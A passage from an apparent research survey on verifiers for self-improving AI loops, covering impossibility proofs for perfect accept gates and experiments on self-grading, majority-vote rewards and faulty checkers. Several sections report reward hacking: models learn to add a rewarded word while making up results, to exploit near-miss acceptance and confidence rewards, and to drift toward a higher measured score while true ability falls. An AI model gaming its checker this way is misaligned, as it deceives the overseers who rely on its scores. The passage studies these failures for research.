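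Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, reports further objections from a researcher at the Swiss laboratory where Schmidhuber devised the Gödel machine. Proofs rest on idealized assumptions about the world, and finding a provably good change takes either great foresight or an impossibly long search. Löb's theorem is another obstacle, because it implies that a consistent proof system can't show in general that whatever it proves is true. A machine therefore has trouble verifying a successor that reasons the way it does. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, warn that such a machine may be unable to make even obviously good changes to itself, and that giving it more power to reason about itself risks inconsistency, which could let obviously bad changes through.

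Testing also relies on the assumption that agents with higher scores are better at producing improved agents. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Schmidhuber's group, checked this in two systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. It compared each agent's benchmark score with the best score its descendants later reached. The correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44, so a good score was only a weak sign of good descendants. Pooling the results of an agent's existing descendants gave better forecasts, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 on two benchmarks. But these are still forecasts of benchmark scores, which are themselves a proxy.

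### A program that is good only if rejected

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether an automatic accept decision could ever be free of errors. They model the verifier as a gate, a program that reads the current program and a candidate replacement and always stops with a verdict.

A gate is **sound** if it never accepts a non-improvement, and **complete** if it never rejects an improvement. In earlier terms, a sound gate has a false positive rate of 0 and a complete gate has a true positive rate of 1, but these must hold for every possible pair of programs, not just on average. Their first theorem is that no gate is both sound and complete.

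In the proof, a program's true score is 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a gate is sound and complete for this score.

1. Let the current program output 0. Its score is 0, so a candidate is an improvement exactly when it scores 1.
2. Construct a candidate that runs the gate on the current program and on the candidate's own code. If the gate accepts, the candidate outputs 0. If the gate rejects, the candidate outputs 1. It always produces an output, because the gate always stops.
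3. Suppose the gate accepts. Then the candidate outputs 0 and scores 0, so the gate has accepted a non-improvement and isn't sound.
4. Suppose the gate rejects. Then the candidate outputs 1 and scores 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement and isn't complete.

Both verdicts are wrong, so there can't be a sound and complete gate.

The candidate in step 2 uses its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result from 1938, guarantees that such a program exists, even though writing it seems to require already having the finished code. For any computable way of turning one program into another, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. Here, the transformation takes a program and returns one that runs the gate on the original and then does the opposite of what the verdict calls for.

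The argument extends from the toy score to any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. Examples include success rate on a benchmark and expected reward in a simulated environment.

Much of this was already known from Rice's theorem (1951), which states that no program can decide for every program whether it has a given property of behavior, unless all programs have the property or none do. "Scores higher than the current program" is such a property, and Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's. Their proof does add a concrete example, a program that uses the gate's own verdict to make that verdict wrong.

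Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use Rice's theorem in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* to argue that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary model is aligned. They recommend building guarantees into a system's architecture, such as a guarantee that it always halts, instead of inspecting arbitrary models afterwards. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the theorem to self-modification and concludes that such limits constrain self-improvement but do not rule it out.

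### Searching, randomness and secrecy

A loop could work without a correct verdict on every candidate if it had a searcher that looks through a list of proposals and returns an improvement whenever the list contains one. Rice's theorem doesn't cover this easier task, but Moser and colleagues prove that it is also impossible, even if the searcher can read the code that generates the list.

Their counterexample is a list with one new program, followed by endless copies of the current one. The new program runs the searcher and outputs 0 if the searcher picks it, and 1 otherwise. So neither the new program, if picked, nor a copy of the current one is an improvement. If the searcher returns nothing, it misses an improvement, because the new program then outputs 1.

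Randomness doesn't help. Suppose a gate flips coins and gives the right verdict on every pair of programs with a probability of at least two-thirds. If it always stops, each pair has only finitely many possible sequences of coin flips, so a deterministic program could simulate them all and give the more likely verdict. That program would be a perfect gate, which the first theorem rules out.

The theorem concerns a gate that is right two-thirds of the time on each program anyone could write. The example verifier in the previous section, which accepts 90% of good candidates and 20% of bad ones, is consistent with this because its rates are averages over the candidates that a loop happens to produce. A verifier with those averages can still be wrong every time about particular programs.

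Keeping the gate secret makes it harder for a proposer to construct the program that defeats it, but the program still exists. Even if a gate remembers earlier cases, for each state of its memory there is some program it gets wrong.

### Giving up half of the guarantee

A gate can trivially be sound by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything. The Gödel machine is a more useful sound gate, which accepts only improvements that a fixed proof system can prove. But Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements.

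*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The user declares a score and sets a limit, say 5%, on the probability that the system ever accepts a change that doesn't improve that score. The system divides the 5% among its attempts. In one scheme, attempt k gets 5% divided by k(k+1), which is 2.5% for the first, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. The total never exceeds 5%, however many attempts there are.

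The drawback is that later changes need more evidence. By the paper's formula for a simple test, about 9,500 paired comparisons between the old and new versions are enough to give the system a 90% chance of accepting a change that raises the score by five percentage points on the first attempt. On the hundredth attempt, it takes about 20,000. A one-point improvement needs 25 times as many comparisons. But a rule that used far less evidence, adopting whatever looked better on eight test tasks, accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement in 76.5% of 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each.

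Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, finds a much harsher trade-off for gates that classify changes as safe or unsafe using features that overlap between the two groups. Suppose the features of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, and the gate must judge a million changes with false positive rates that add up to no more than 1. Even the best possible classifier then accepts only about 87 of a million safe changes. A gate that accepted half of the safe changes and provably no unsafe ones would accept 500,000.

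This limit comes from keeping the total risk fixed while the number of changes grows, which forces the classifier to become extremely strict. Self-reference plays no part in it. Scrivens avoids the limit with a gate that accepts only changes small enough that they provably can't cross a safety boundary. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, such a gate accepted 35% of safe changes and no unsafe ones. For the larger modifications tested, though, the guarantee depended on the accuracy of an estimate of how sensitive the model was to changes.

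### Time limits restore the guarantee, but for a different score

Moser and colleagues also show that a searcher can recover both halves of the guarantee by limiting the time for generating each candidate, the time for running it, and the number of proposals. The searcher runs each proposal up to the running-time limit and returns the first that scores higher than the current program. It always stops, returns only candidates that score higher within that limit, and never misses such a candidate if the proposals arrive in time.

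The self-referential trick no longer works, because the candidate would have to run the searcher inside itself. The searcher may need to run each candidate for the full time limit, so it takes longer than that limit. The candidate would time out before the searcher finished, and so score 0. The limits can vary from case to case, as long as the searcher can calculate them in advance.

However, the guarantee covers only the bounded score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that shows how much this can matter. In a version with six tasks, a program can solve each task within the time limit, solve it too slowly, or fail it. The bounded score counts only the fast solutions, and the true score also counts the slow ones.

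| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Failed | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one slow solution and breaks another. A gate that is perfect for the bounded score accepts all three updates, and the system ends up solving half as many tasks as at the start. This is worse than a plateau, because true quality falls while the measured score rises. By the end the two scores are equal, so somebody who checked only the final version would conclude that the benchmark was accurate.

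No program in this series refers to the gate or contains code meant to trick it. The problem can also arise without time limits. The numbers would be the same if the "slow" tasks were ones that the test suite didn't include, and each update gained one tested task and lost two untested ones.

A longer time limit would expose the loss, so Moser and colleagues suggest keeping a short limit for individual rounds and occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one. However, the same construction works against any fixed limit if the slow solutions are slow enough. How fast a system can drift when its proposals adapt to the re-evaluation schedule is an open question. The construction shows only that drift is possible, and experiments are needed to measure how often real updates trade away unmeasured abilities.

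### How much this matters for ordinary loops

The impossibility theorems concern a gate that must judge every program correctly, including programs that run for any length of time and depend on the gate. Ordinary loops have timeouts and finite lists of candidates, so the theorems don't show that these loops fail. Moser and colleagues "do not claim that any particular system is broken". Schmidhuber had earlier made a similar point, that the infinite domains in Rice's theorem are irrelevant to a machine that deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime.

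A proposer can realistically depend on the gate without seeing its code, though, because it can ask for verdicts, read the reviewer's comments or learn from past decisions. Generating candidates with no information about the gate would block the self-referential construction, but a loop that trains on what it accepted last round can't do that, since its next candidates depend on the gate's earlier verdicts. In practice, training can pick up exploitable errors without any self-reference, as later experiments show.

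The theorems also don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because they cover only procedures a computer can carry out. Moser and colleagues call this "a design lesson rather than a loophole" and recommend occasionally grounding decisions outside the loop. But being outside the theorems' scope doesn't show that people judge well. The experts in the study by Dong and colleagues missed more than half of the planted errors, and a candidate that could predict a person's verdict could defeat that person the same way it defeats a program.

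They also advise limiting what the automatic part has to guarantee. Besides timeouts and finite lists of proposals, they recommend restricting the kinds of change a system may propose, trying changes in a sandbox, deploying them in stages, and using checks that reject some good changes to keep out bad ones. Wu and colleagues add that their guarantee holds only if accepted changes can't alter the evaluator, its test data or the record of how much of the error budget the system has used. Steunebrink's alternative to proof, as Kumar describes it, is to make small, reversible changes, phase them in slowly and drop them if they work badly in practice. This amounts to a smaller h in the earlier illustration of lasting changes.

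## Training experiments: models that grade their own work

The easiest verifier to obtain for a self-improving loop is the model itself. Researchers call a loop closed if everything it learns from, except the questions, comes from that one model. Experiments on closed loops mostly use mathematics and logic problems with known answers. Researchers keep the answers out of the loop but need them to measure how often the model's verdicts are right, and to train a second copy of the model on correct verdicts for comparison.

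Experiments in which a model grades its own work can show how far self-grading falls short of an oracle on the kind of problem tested. They can't establish a limit for loops that run code, look things up or use a different model as the verifier, because those loops get information from outside the model.

### How much self-checking adds

Song and colleagues measured the generation-verification gap on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, for 21 openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. They used base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, because that training may already include some self-improvement. Each model wrote 128 answers to each question and checked every answer once. One method scored each answer by the probability the model assigned to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In others, the model wrote a short justification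 followed by a verdict or a grade from 1 to 10, or compared pairs of answers in a knockout tournament.

The gains were modest. Qwen-1.5 with 72 billion parameters (72B) answered 74.6% of the questions correctly, and its justified verdicts raised that by 3.6 points. For the smallest Qwen-1.5, with half a billion parameters, the change was between −3.7 and +0.4 points, depending on the method. Song and colleagues conclude that small models such as this one, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B can't improve themselves. But in their full results, the one-word method raised the scores of the last two by up to 4.6 and 2.3 points, although written verdicts and grades raised them by less than one.

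The relative gap, which measures the gain against the room left for improvement, grew with pre-training compute. With grades from 1 to 10, it rose from about zero for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 15% for the largest, with a dip in the middle. The absolute gap showed no such trend. The trend was also absent in two of the three families of instruction-trained models tested, so it may not carry over to the models people use.

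They then paired different generators and verifiers. The gap grew when the verifier was larger and shrank when the generator was larger, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot.

A model can fail to benefit from checking its own work even when checking is easier than solving in principle. Anyone can check a completed 4-by-4 Sudoku by looking for repeated digits, but most of the models gained nothing from checking their own solutions. Qwen-2 72B, an exception, solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and keeping only the solutions it approved raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. Song and colleagues suspect that most models had practised checking mathematics during pre-training but not Sudoku.

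### Repeated rounds

When four Qwen-1.5 models were each trained repeatedly on the answers they had approved, the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds. The 72B model took about as many rounds as the 7B model. With one-word verdicts, the gap disappeared after a single round.

The answers also became less varied. After training, the 7B model was more likely to solve a question in a few attempts but less likely to solve it in many, so some correct answers that used to appear occasionally no longer did. To find out why, Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other verifiers. The loss disappeared when they used true labels but remained when they used the much stronger 72B model. Training on its own outputs was therefore not enough to cause the loss. The model probably settled on wrong answers that the verifier had accepted.

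### Self-grading against an oracle

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) directly compares self-grading with oracle labels. Its main task is Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who is which from what they say. Every puzzle has exactly one solution, and puzzles with more people are harder.

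For each training puzzle, the model wrote eight solutions and judged each one 16 times. In the standard setting, a solution counted as good if at least 60% of the verdicts were "correct" and as bad if at least 60% were "incorrect". The researchers dropped the rest. Training then made the good solutions more likely relative to the bad ones. In a second method, the model criticised a solution and revised it, for up to four rounds. Whenever its verdict changed from "incorrect" to "correct", the two versions became a training pair. The oracle comparison used the first method, with the true solutions in place of the model's verdicts.

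The models trained on puzzles with two or three people and took tests with two to eight. This was their accuracy after one round:

| Model | Before training | Self-grading | Repeated critique | Oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |

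(For the Gemma models, the self-grading column shows the best of four thresholds.)

Further training on puzzles with four or five people helped the 4B model somewhat. It reached 44.8% by grading itself, compared with 53.3% with oracle labels in both stages. Its best self-graded result was still below its result after a single round of training with oracle labels.

Repeating the training on the original puzzles gave accuracies of 40.7%, 43.3% and 44.1% in successive rounds. The small gain in the third round is doubtful, because 44.1% was the best result from four thresholds and the other three all scored below the second round. The model could still have learned more, since accuracy rose to about 53% when Qi and colleagues used oracle labels for the final round instead.

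They also tested the verifiers on 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions. Before training, the 4B model accepted 26 of the correct solutions and 21 of the incorrect ones, a Youden's index (J) of 0.10. After a round of self-grading, it accepted 31 correct and 9 incorrect solutions, a J of 0.44. The 1B model's J rose from 0.02 to 0.14. With samples this small, a J of 0.10 could easily be chance, but the pattern fits the theory. A slightly informative verifier was enough to start the 4B model improving, and its verdicts improved along with its solutions, as in Sun and colleagues' solver-verifier equations.

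### What the 12B exception shows

With repeated critique, the 12B model finished 0.8 points behind the oracle version, which is within the variation between test runs. A closed loop therefore doesn't always do worse than one with an oracle. Critique gives the loop more than a verdict of right or wrong, because it can locate a mistake, and the revision can then produce a correct solution that wasn't among the original attempts.

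This works only if revisions fix more solutions than they break. In 100 examples, one revision by the 4B model fixed 27 of 41 wrong solutions and broke 12 of 59 correct ones. The 1B model broke nearly as many as it fixed, and the table shows no gain for it.

The near-tie is weaker evidence about the value of correct labels. The oracle version had true labels but no critiques or revised solutions, and it might have scored higher with them. Oracle labels also added only six points for this model, so the gap to close was small. For Qwen2.5 7B, they added 13 points, and repeated critique recovered only two of those.

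Self-grading mostly made the models more reliable at what they could already do. Over three rounds, the 4B model's accuracy in a single try rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share of puzzles that it solved at least once in 32 tries hardly moved, from 78.0% to 78.8%. (Diversity didn't fall here, unlike in Song and colleagues' experiments.)

The gains were also much smaller outside the puzzles. After training on 20,000 self-graded examples from a broader collection of reasoning problems, the 4B model improved by 1.6 points on competition mathematics and 2.9 on problems about tables, but it didn't improve on grade-school mathematics. Doubling the data to 40,000 examples added little and made some scores worse. Many of the training problems had no answer that a program could check, so Qi and colleagues couldn't tell whether bad verdicts or a mismatch between the training and test problems had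 limited the gains.

### Picking the best of one's own answers

Even when one of a model's several tries is correct, a loop still has to identify it. *The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain) tested newer models on this, using 86 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer in eight tries on 54.7% of the problems. When it had to choose one of its eight answers, it chose correctly on 41.9%. This recovered 36% of what a perfect choice would have added, and Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. Majority voting didn't solve this selection problem either.

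In Jain's experiment, a stronger verifier from another model family raised the share of correct choices by 3.5 points over self-selection, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points. Song and colleagues found the same pattern with mixed pairs, but on Jain's 86 problems these differences amount to only three and two problems, respectively. The shortfall in self-selection is better supported because it amounts to eleven problems. Jain also reports that the stronger generator had the larger shortfall and concludes that the problem grows with ability, but two models are too few to establish that.

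### Rewarding the most common answer

Many closed loops skip the grading step and reward agreement instead. The model answers a question several times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every attempt that matches it gets a reward. This verifier is perfect, with a J of 1, on questions where the most common answer is right, but where that answer is wrong, it rejects every correct answer and accepts only wrong ones, so J is below zero.

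He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched the model's own majority vote. At first the model matched or beat a copy trained on true answers, but then its accuracy fell while the majority reward kept rising. They tried five rewards based on agreement or confidence and tuned four training settings for each. Nearly every run eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings they found for majority voting, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

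Their mathematical explanation is that each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer. If each update doubles those odds, an answer that starts with a 40% share rises to 57%, 73%, 84% and then 91% over four updates, whether or not it is correct. If the majority answer never changes, the model ends up giving it every time.

This also explains how the rewards can be accurate at first and get worse. Suppose that in ten attempts the correct answer appears once, one wrong answer appears three times, and six other wrong answers appear once each. The majority label is wrong, but six of the ten rewards are right, because the six other wrong answers correctly get no reward. Once nine attempts give the same wrong answer, at most one reward in ten is right. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which only 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start but 92% of the rewards were. In one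 run by He and colleagues, reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps.

### Why the early gains are real

Surprisingly, training on so many wrong labels still helps. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) argues that looking at one question at a time is misleading, because each training step combines the effects of many questions. At normal batch sizes, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Wrong labels that push the model in unrelated directions mostly cancel out, while correct labels push in a shared direction and add up.

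One experiment compared the updates that majority labels and true labels would cause, using the same responses for both. Across five models, the two updates pointed in the same direction on average, to within measurement error. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of 256 questions, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

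The cancellation fails if the errors follow a pattern. When Wilson and colleagues flipped 20% of the true rewards at random, the expected direction of the update didn't change. When they flipped the same share by a rule, punishing the longest correct responses and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, the update's alignment with the true direction fell from 1 to 0.29. When they flipped 31% by that rule, the update pointed slightly the wrong way.

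Even so, majority labels weren't as good as true ones. After 20 steps on Qwen3-4B-Base, single-try accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 24 points with majority labels and 26 with true labels. The gap was larger for a majority vote over 64 tries, where accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with true labels. Training on majority labels brought the model's single answers closer to its consensus but barely improved the consensus itself. Since the consensus was also the verifier, there was little left to learn from.

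### How long runs collapse

Twenty steps are too few to show the collapse that He and colleagues observed. Over longer runs, errors can become shared across questions, and a large batch can't average shared errors away. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues mathematically that majority rewards push a model toward the same answer to every question, because all questions draw on the same parameters. In a run that Gupta and Joshi cite from the same work, accuracy on the training questions fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose.

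The way reinforcement learning scales rewards makes it harder for a model to recover from a wrong majority answer. *JURY-RL* (2026), which uses a proof checker to confirm majority answers, points out that the penalty for disagreeing grows with the size of the majority. If five of ten attempts agree and get the reward, they each score +1 after scaling and the others score −1. If nine agree, they each score only +0.33 and the remaining attempt scores −3, even though it may be the only correct one when the majority is wrong.

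Models can also exploit rewards based on their own confidence, even when no outside judge is involved. He et al. found that rewarding the probability of a whole response made responses too short, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word led to repetitive text, because repeated words are easy to predict.

How soon a run collapsed depended heavily on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, collapsed by step 40. A small Qwen model that had already trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout.

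In runs of 600 steps, training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer but collapsed with 512 or more. He et al. also trained the model on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was almost always wrong, and it still improved on other tests. They suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much else.

But training on a small set of problems can also fail. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on AIME 2025 problems, where its majority answers were nearly all wrong. Its answers became almost unanimous, and its accuracy fell to zero. This may be compatible with He and colleagues' result if the accuracy was measured on the training problems themselves, because their model also settled on wrong answers to its 32 training problems, and its gains were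 on other problems.

Average scores can hide such losses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models in which majority-vote training lost the correct answer on 21.6% of problems and gained one on only 0.7%, while average single-try accuracy stayed flat or rose.

A closed loop did better when the model checked something other than its own consensus. He and colleagues also trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The model checked its own expressions, and reward accuracy dropped around step 200 as it began to exploit its own checking. Accuracy then recovered to above 0.5, and true performance kept rising. These models can check arithmetic easily, and whether an expression is correct doesn't depend on how often the model produces it. The result was still fragile, because the base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while an instruction-trained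 version succeeded with both. Another remedy is to get outside labels for a few well-chosen problems.

### Questions of fact

A model can recheck a calculation by working through it again, but a trivia answer may have no steps to rework. Song and colleagues tested self-checking on 3,610 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% correctly. Self-checking never added as much as one percentage point for any model, and it often lowered accuracy slightly. They plausibly explain that a model that doesn't know the answer usually can't tell whether a proposed answer is right. They used only the one-word method here, so written checks might do better.

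In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it, and in most cases more training closed the gap. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with real data. For stock index prices and basketball scores, which many sources report, recall caught up with recognition for recent years, but for lottery numbers it never fully did.

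A closed loop may not be able to use this gap. Davidson and colleagues mainly tested whether models could judge answers that the researchers supplied, whereas a loop has to reject the model's own wrong answers, which the model already finds plausible. And if a model can recognise a fact but almost never produces it, the loop has almost no correct answers to keep.

Changed facts cause a different problem. When Davidson and colleagues retrained the models with a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. The new training data contained nothing to indicate that the old answer was wrong. A loop that relied on such a model to check facts would keep accepting outdated answers.

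## Training experiments: checkers that make mistakes

Most training loops use a verifier that is separate from the model being trained, such as a program with an answer key, a test suite or a second model. It can supply information that the model lacks, but it also makes mistakes. To find out which mistakes matter, researchers take a task with an accurate checker, corrupt the checker's verdicts in a chosen way, train a model on the corrupted verdicts and measure its progress with the original checker.

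### How often real checkers are wrong

The 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed include many measurements of real checkers. Programs that compare an answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but they reject between 7% and 14% of right answers on average. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of right answers. Many of these rejections come from differences in formatting and notation. For example, a checker that compares text may treat "0.5" and "1/2" as different answers. In one audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of correct answers, which were written in equivalent forms.

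Test suites mostly err the other way, by accepting wrong programs. The original tests for MBPP, the set of short Python problems mentioned earlier, accept 15.3% of the programs that a more thorough suite rejects (although about half of those programs turn out to be correct on inspection). For 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, an attacker who could keep revising found a wrong patch that passes the tests. That is the share of test suites that can be beaten, and an ordinary wrong patch is less likely to pass. When language models wrote extra tests to catch wrong patches that the original tests missed, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the correct patch.

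AI judges err mostly by accepting wrong answers. On MATH-500, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker on the same benchmark accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. That gives the judge a J of 0.50 and the rule-based checker 0.90. Exceptions include a trained scoring model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

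### Random errors mostly slow training

Rad and colleagues tested their theory by randomly corrupting the verdicts of Python test suites. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on about 10,000 programming problems, with five runs for each setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the held-out problems in a single try.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
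|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model improved when J was above zero, hardly changed at zero, and lost almost all of its ability at −0.1. The loss is surprisingly large for an only slightly misleading verifier. Rad and colleagues suggest that the model may have written longer responses as it got worse. The training software cut these off and gave them no reward, which would have pushed J down further.

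The verifier with a J of 0.7 has the same error rates as the example verifier used earlier. Training with it gained 5.8 points, compared with 8 points with accurate verdicts. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so they can't show whether training with noisy verdicts would eventually have caught up.

Of the two verifiers with a J of 0.3, the one that made false positives did more harm. Rad and colleagues connect this to their result about the last stage of training, but that result implies the opposite, because false negatives slow the last stage. Their equation does explain the difference at the start of training. At an accuracy of 12.8%, it predicts that the model will improve more than twice as fast with the verifier that makes only false negatives.

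Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, tested heavier noise on mathematics. They reversed the verdict on every attempt at a random 40% of the questions, which lowers J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with accurate verdicts in training. Training failed when they reversed the verdicts for 50% of the questions, which lowers J to zero.

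Lv and colleagues report that the model started at about 5%, but *Mirage or Method?* (2025), a study of which training signals work on which tasks, measured 40.8% for the same untrained model on the same benchmark. Much of the improvement in Lv and colleagues' experiment therefore probably came from the model learning to present answers in the required form. Random errors still reduced the improvement by only about 4 points, but out of perhaps 35 points rather than 71.

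Tolerance for wrong verdicts also depended on the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 30% of questions, even though J was 0.4, twice its value when Qwen succeeded. Llama did poorly even with accurate verdicts, and Lv and colleagues limit their conclusion to models that already reason well.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found a similar tolerance when they trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP. They reversed all the test results for a random share of problems, choosing again each time a problem came up. The main score, roughly the average share of tests passed, was 0.89 with accurate results. It stayed within 0.01 of that when they reversed results for up to 20% of problems and was 0.02 lower at 30%, but it fell substantially at 40% and above. The title overstates the evidence, because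 the evaluation used only 90 problems and the confidence interval for the change in score at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Plesner and colleagues explain why reversing the verdicts on a whole group of attempts does so little damage. Training scores each attempt against its group's average, so reversing every verdict changes the sign of each score but not its size, and the resulting update is exactly the opposite of the correct one. With 20% of groups reversed, the other 80% still produce correct updates, so the average update is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the correct one. With 40% reversed, it is only 0.2 times the correct one but still points in the right direction.

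Errors on individual attempts are worse than errors on whole groups because they change how the attempts in a group rank against each other. With 10% noise, Plesner and colleagues' best score was 0.891 when results were reversed for whole groups, 0.864 for single attempts and 0.854 for single tests. Lv and colleagues had assumed that noise on individual attempts would only slow training slightly. Plesner and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, but they come from two runs each for the single-attempt and single-test settings.

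### Errors that a model can learn to produce

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with AI judges, which had to predict whether each program would pass. The trained model's score peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs. The smaller judge's approvals were less reliable, but the model's decline could partly explain this, since a judge has more chances to approve wrong programs when more programs are wrong.

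Random errors can't easily explain a decline like this. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the output is correct, while the chance of a systematic error also depends on some other feature of the question or output, such as its wording or how close the answer is to the right one. If the model can control that feature, it can learn to trigger the error or avoid it.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic checker errors on the same task, adding and subtracting several decimal numbers. A program can check these answers perfectly and generate as many new problems as needed. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a perfect checker.

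Random false positives and false negatives, at rates of 20% and 50%, mostly just delayed learning. So did systematic false negatives, even in extreme cases. In one experiment, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then rose. A model can get around this kind of error by changing how it presents its answers, as long as the verifier accepts some form of correct answer. But if the verifier rejects every answer on a subject, changing the presentation doesn't help, because nothing the model writes on that subject earns a reward.

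Systematic false positives did far more damage. When the verifier also accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, the models learned to give approximate answers. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer they produced. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, so the models had almost nothing left to learn from, and true accuracy plateaued below the level reached with the perfect checker.

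In other runs, the verifier accepted any output that contained a particular word. With one word, the model kept working out the sums and added the word, and its accuracy plateaued at 64%. With another, the model switched to imitating a calculation and making up the result. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a perfect verifier.

To predict which of these will happen, Egashira and colleagues define a feature's conditional advantage as the average score that outputs with the feature would get in training if the verifier were an oracle. If 20% of all attempts are correct, a correct attempt scores +2 and a wrong one −0.5. A feature that appears only in wrong outputs then has a conditional advantage of −0.5. If 40% of the outputs with a feature are correct, its conditional advantage is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = +0.5.

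They then repeated the experiment with many different three-token sequences in place of the single word. The results formed a rough pattern:

| Before training, the feature is | Outputs with it are better than average | Outputs with it are worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Accuracy plateaus | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare | The feature can spread, and accuracy plateaus | The feature dies out and does little harm |

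### Why a high J can be misleading

J doesn't capture any of this. Suppose a model works sums out properly in 90% of its attempts and gets 22% of those right. In the other 10%, it takes a shortcut that never gives the right answer. The verifier accepts every correct answer and every shortcut answer, and rejects all the other wrong answers.

This verifier accepts about 12% of wrong answers, so its J is about 0.88, the same as for the code reviewers described at the start. But the shortcut earns a reward every time, while working out the sum earns one only 22% of the time. The shortcut is also much easier to learn than getting the sums right. If training leads the model to use the shortcut every time, accuracy falls to zero.

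J stays at or above zero during this collapse because the verifier accepts every correct answer. Rad and colleagues' equation predicts no decline because it assumes that training can directly make correct answers more common. But a model settles on an approach before it reaches an answer, and training can strengthen an approach that is often rewarded but never right.

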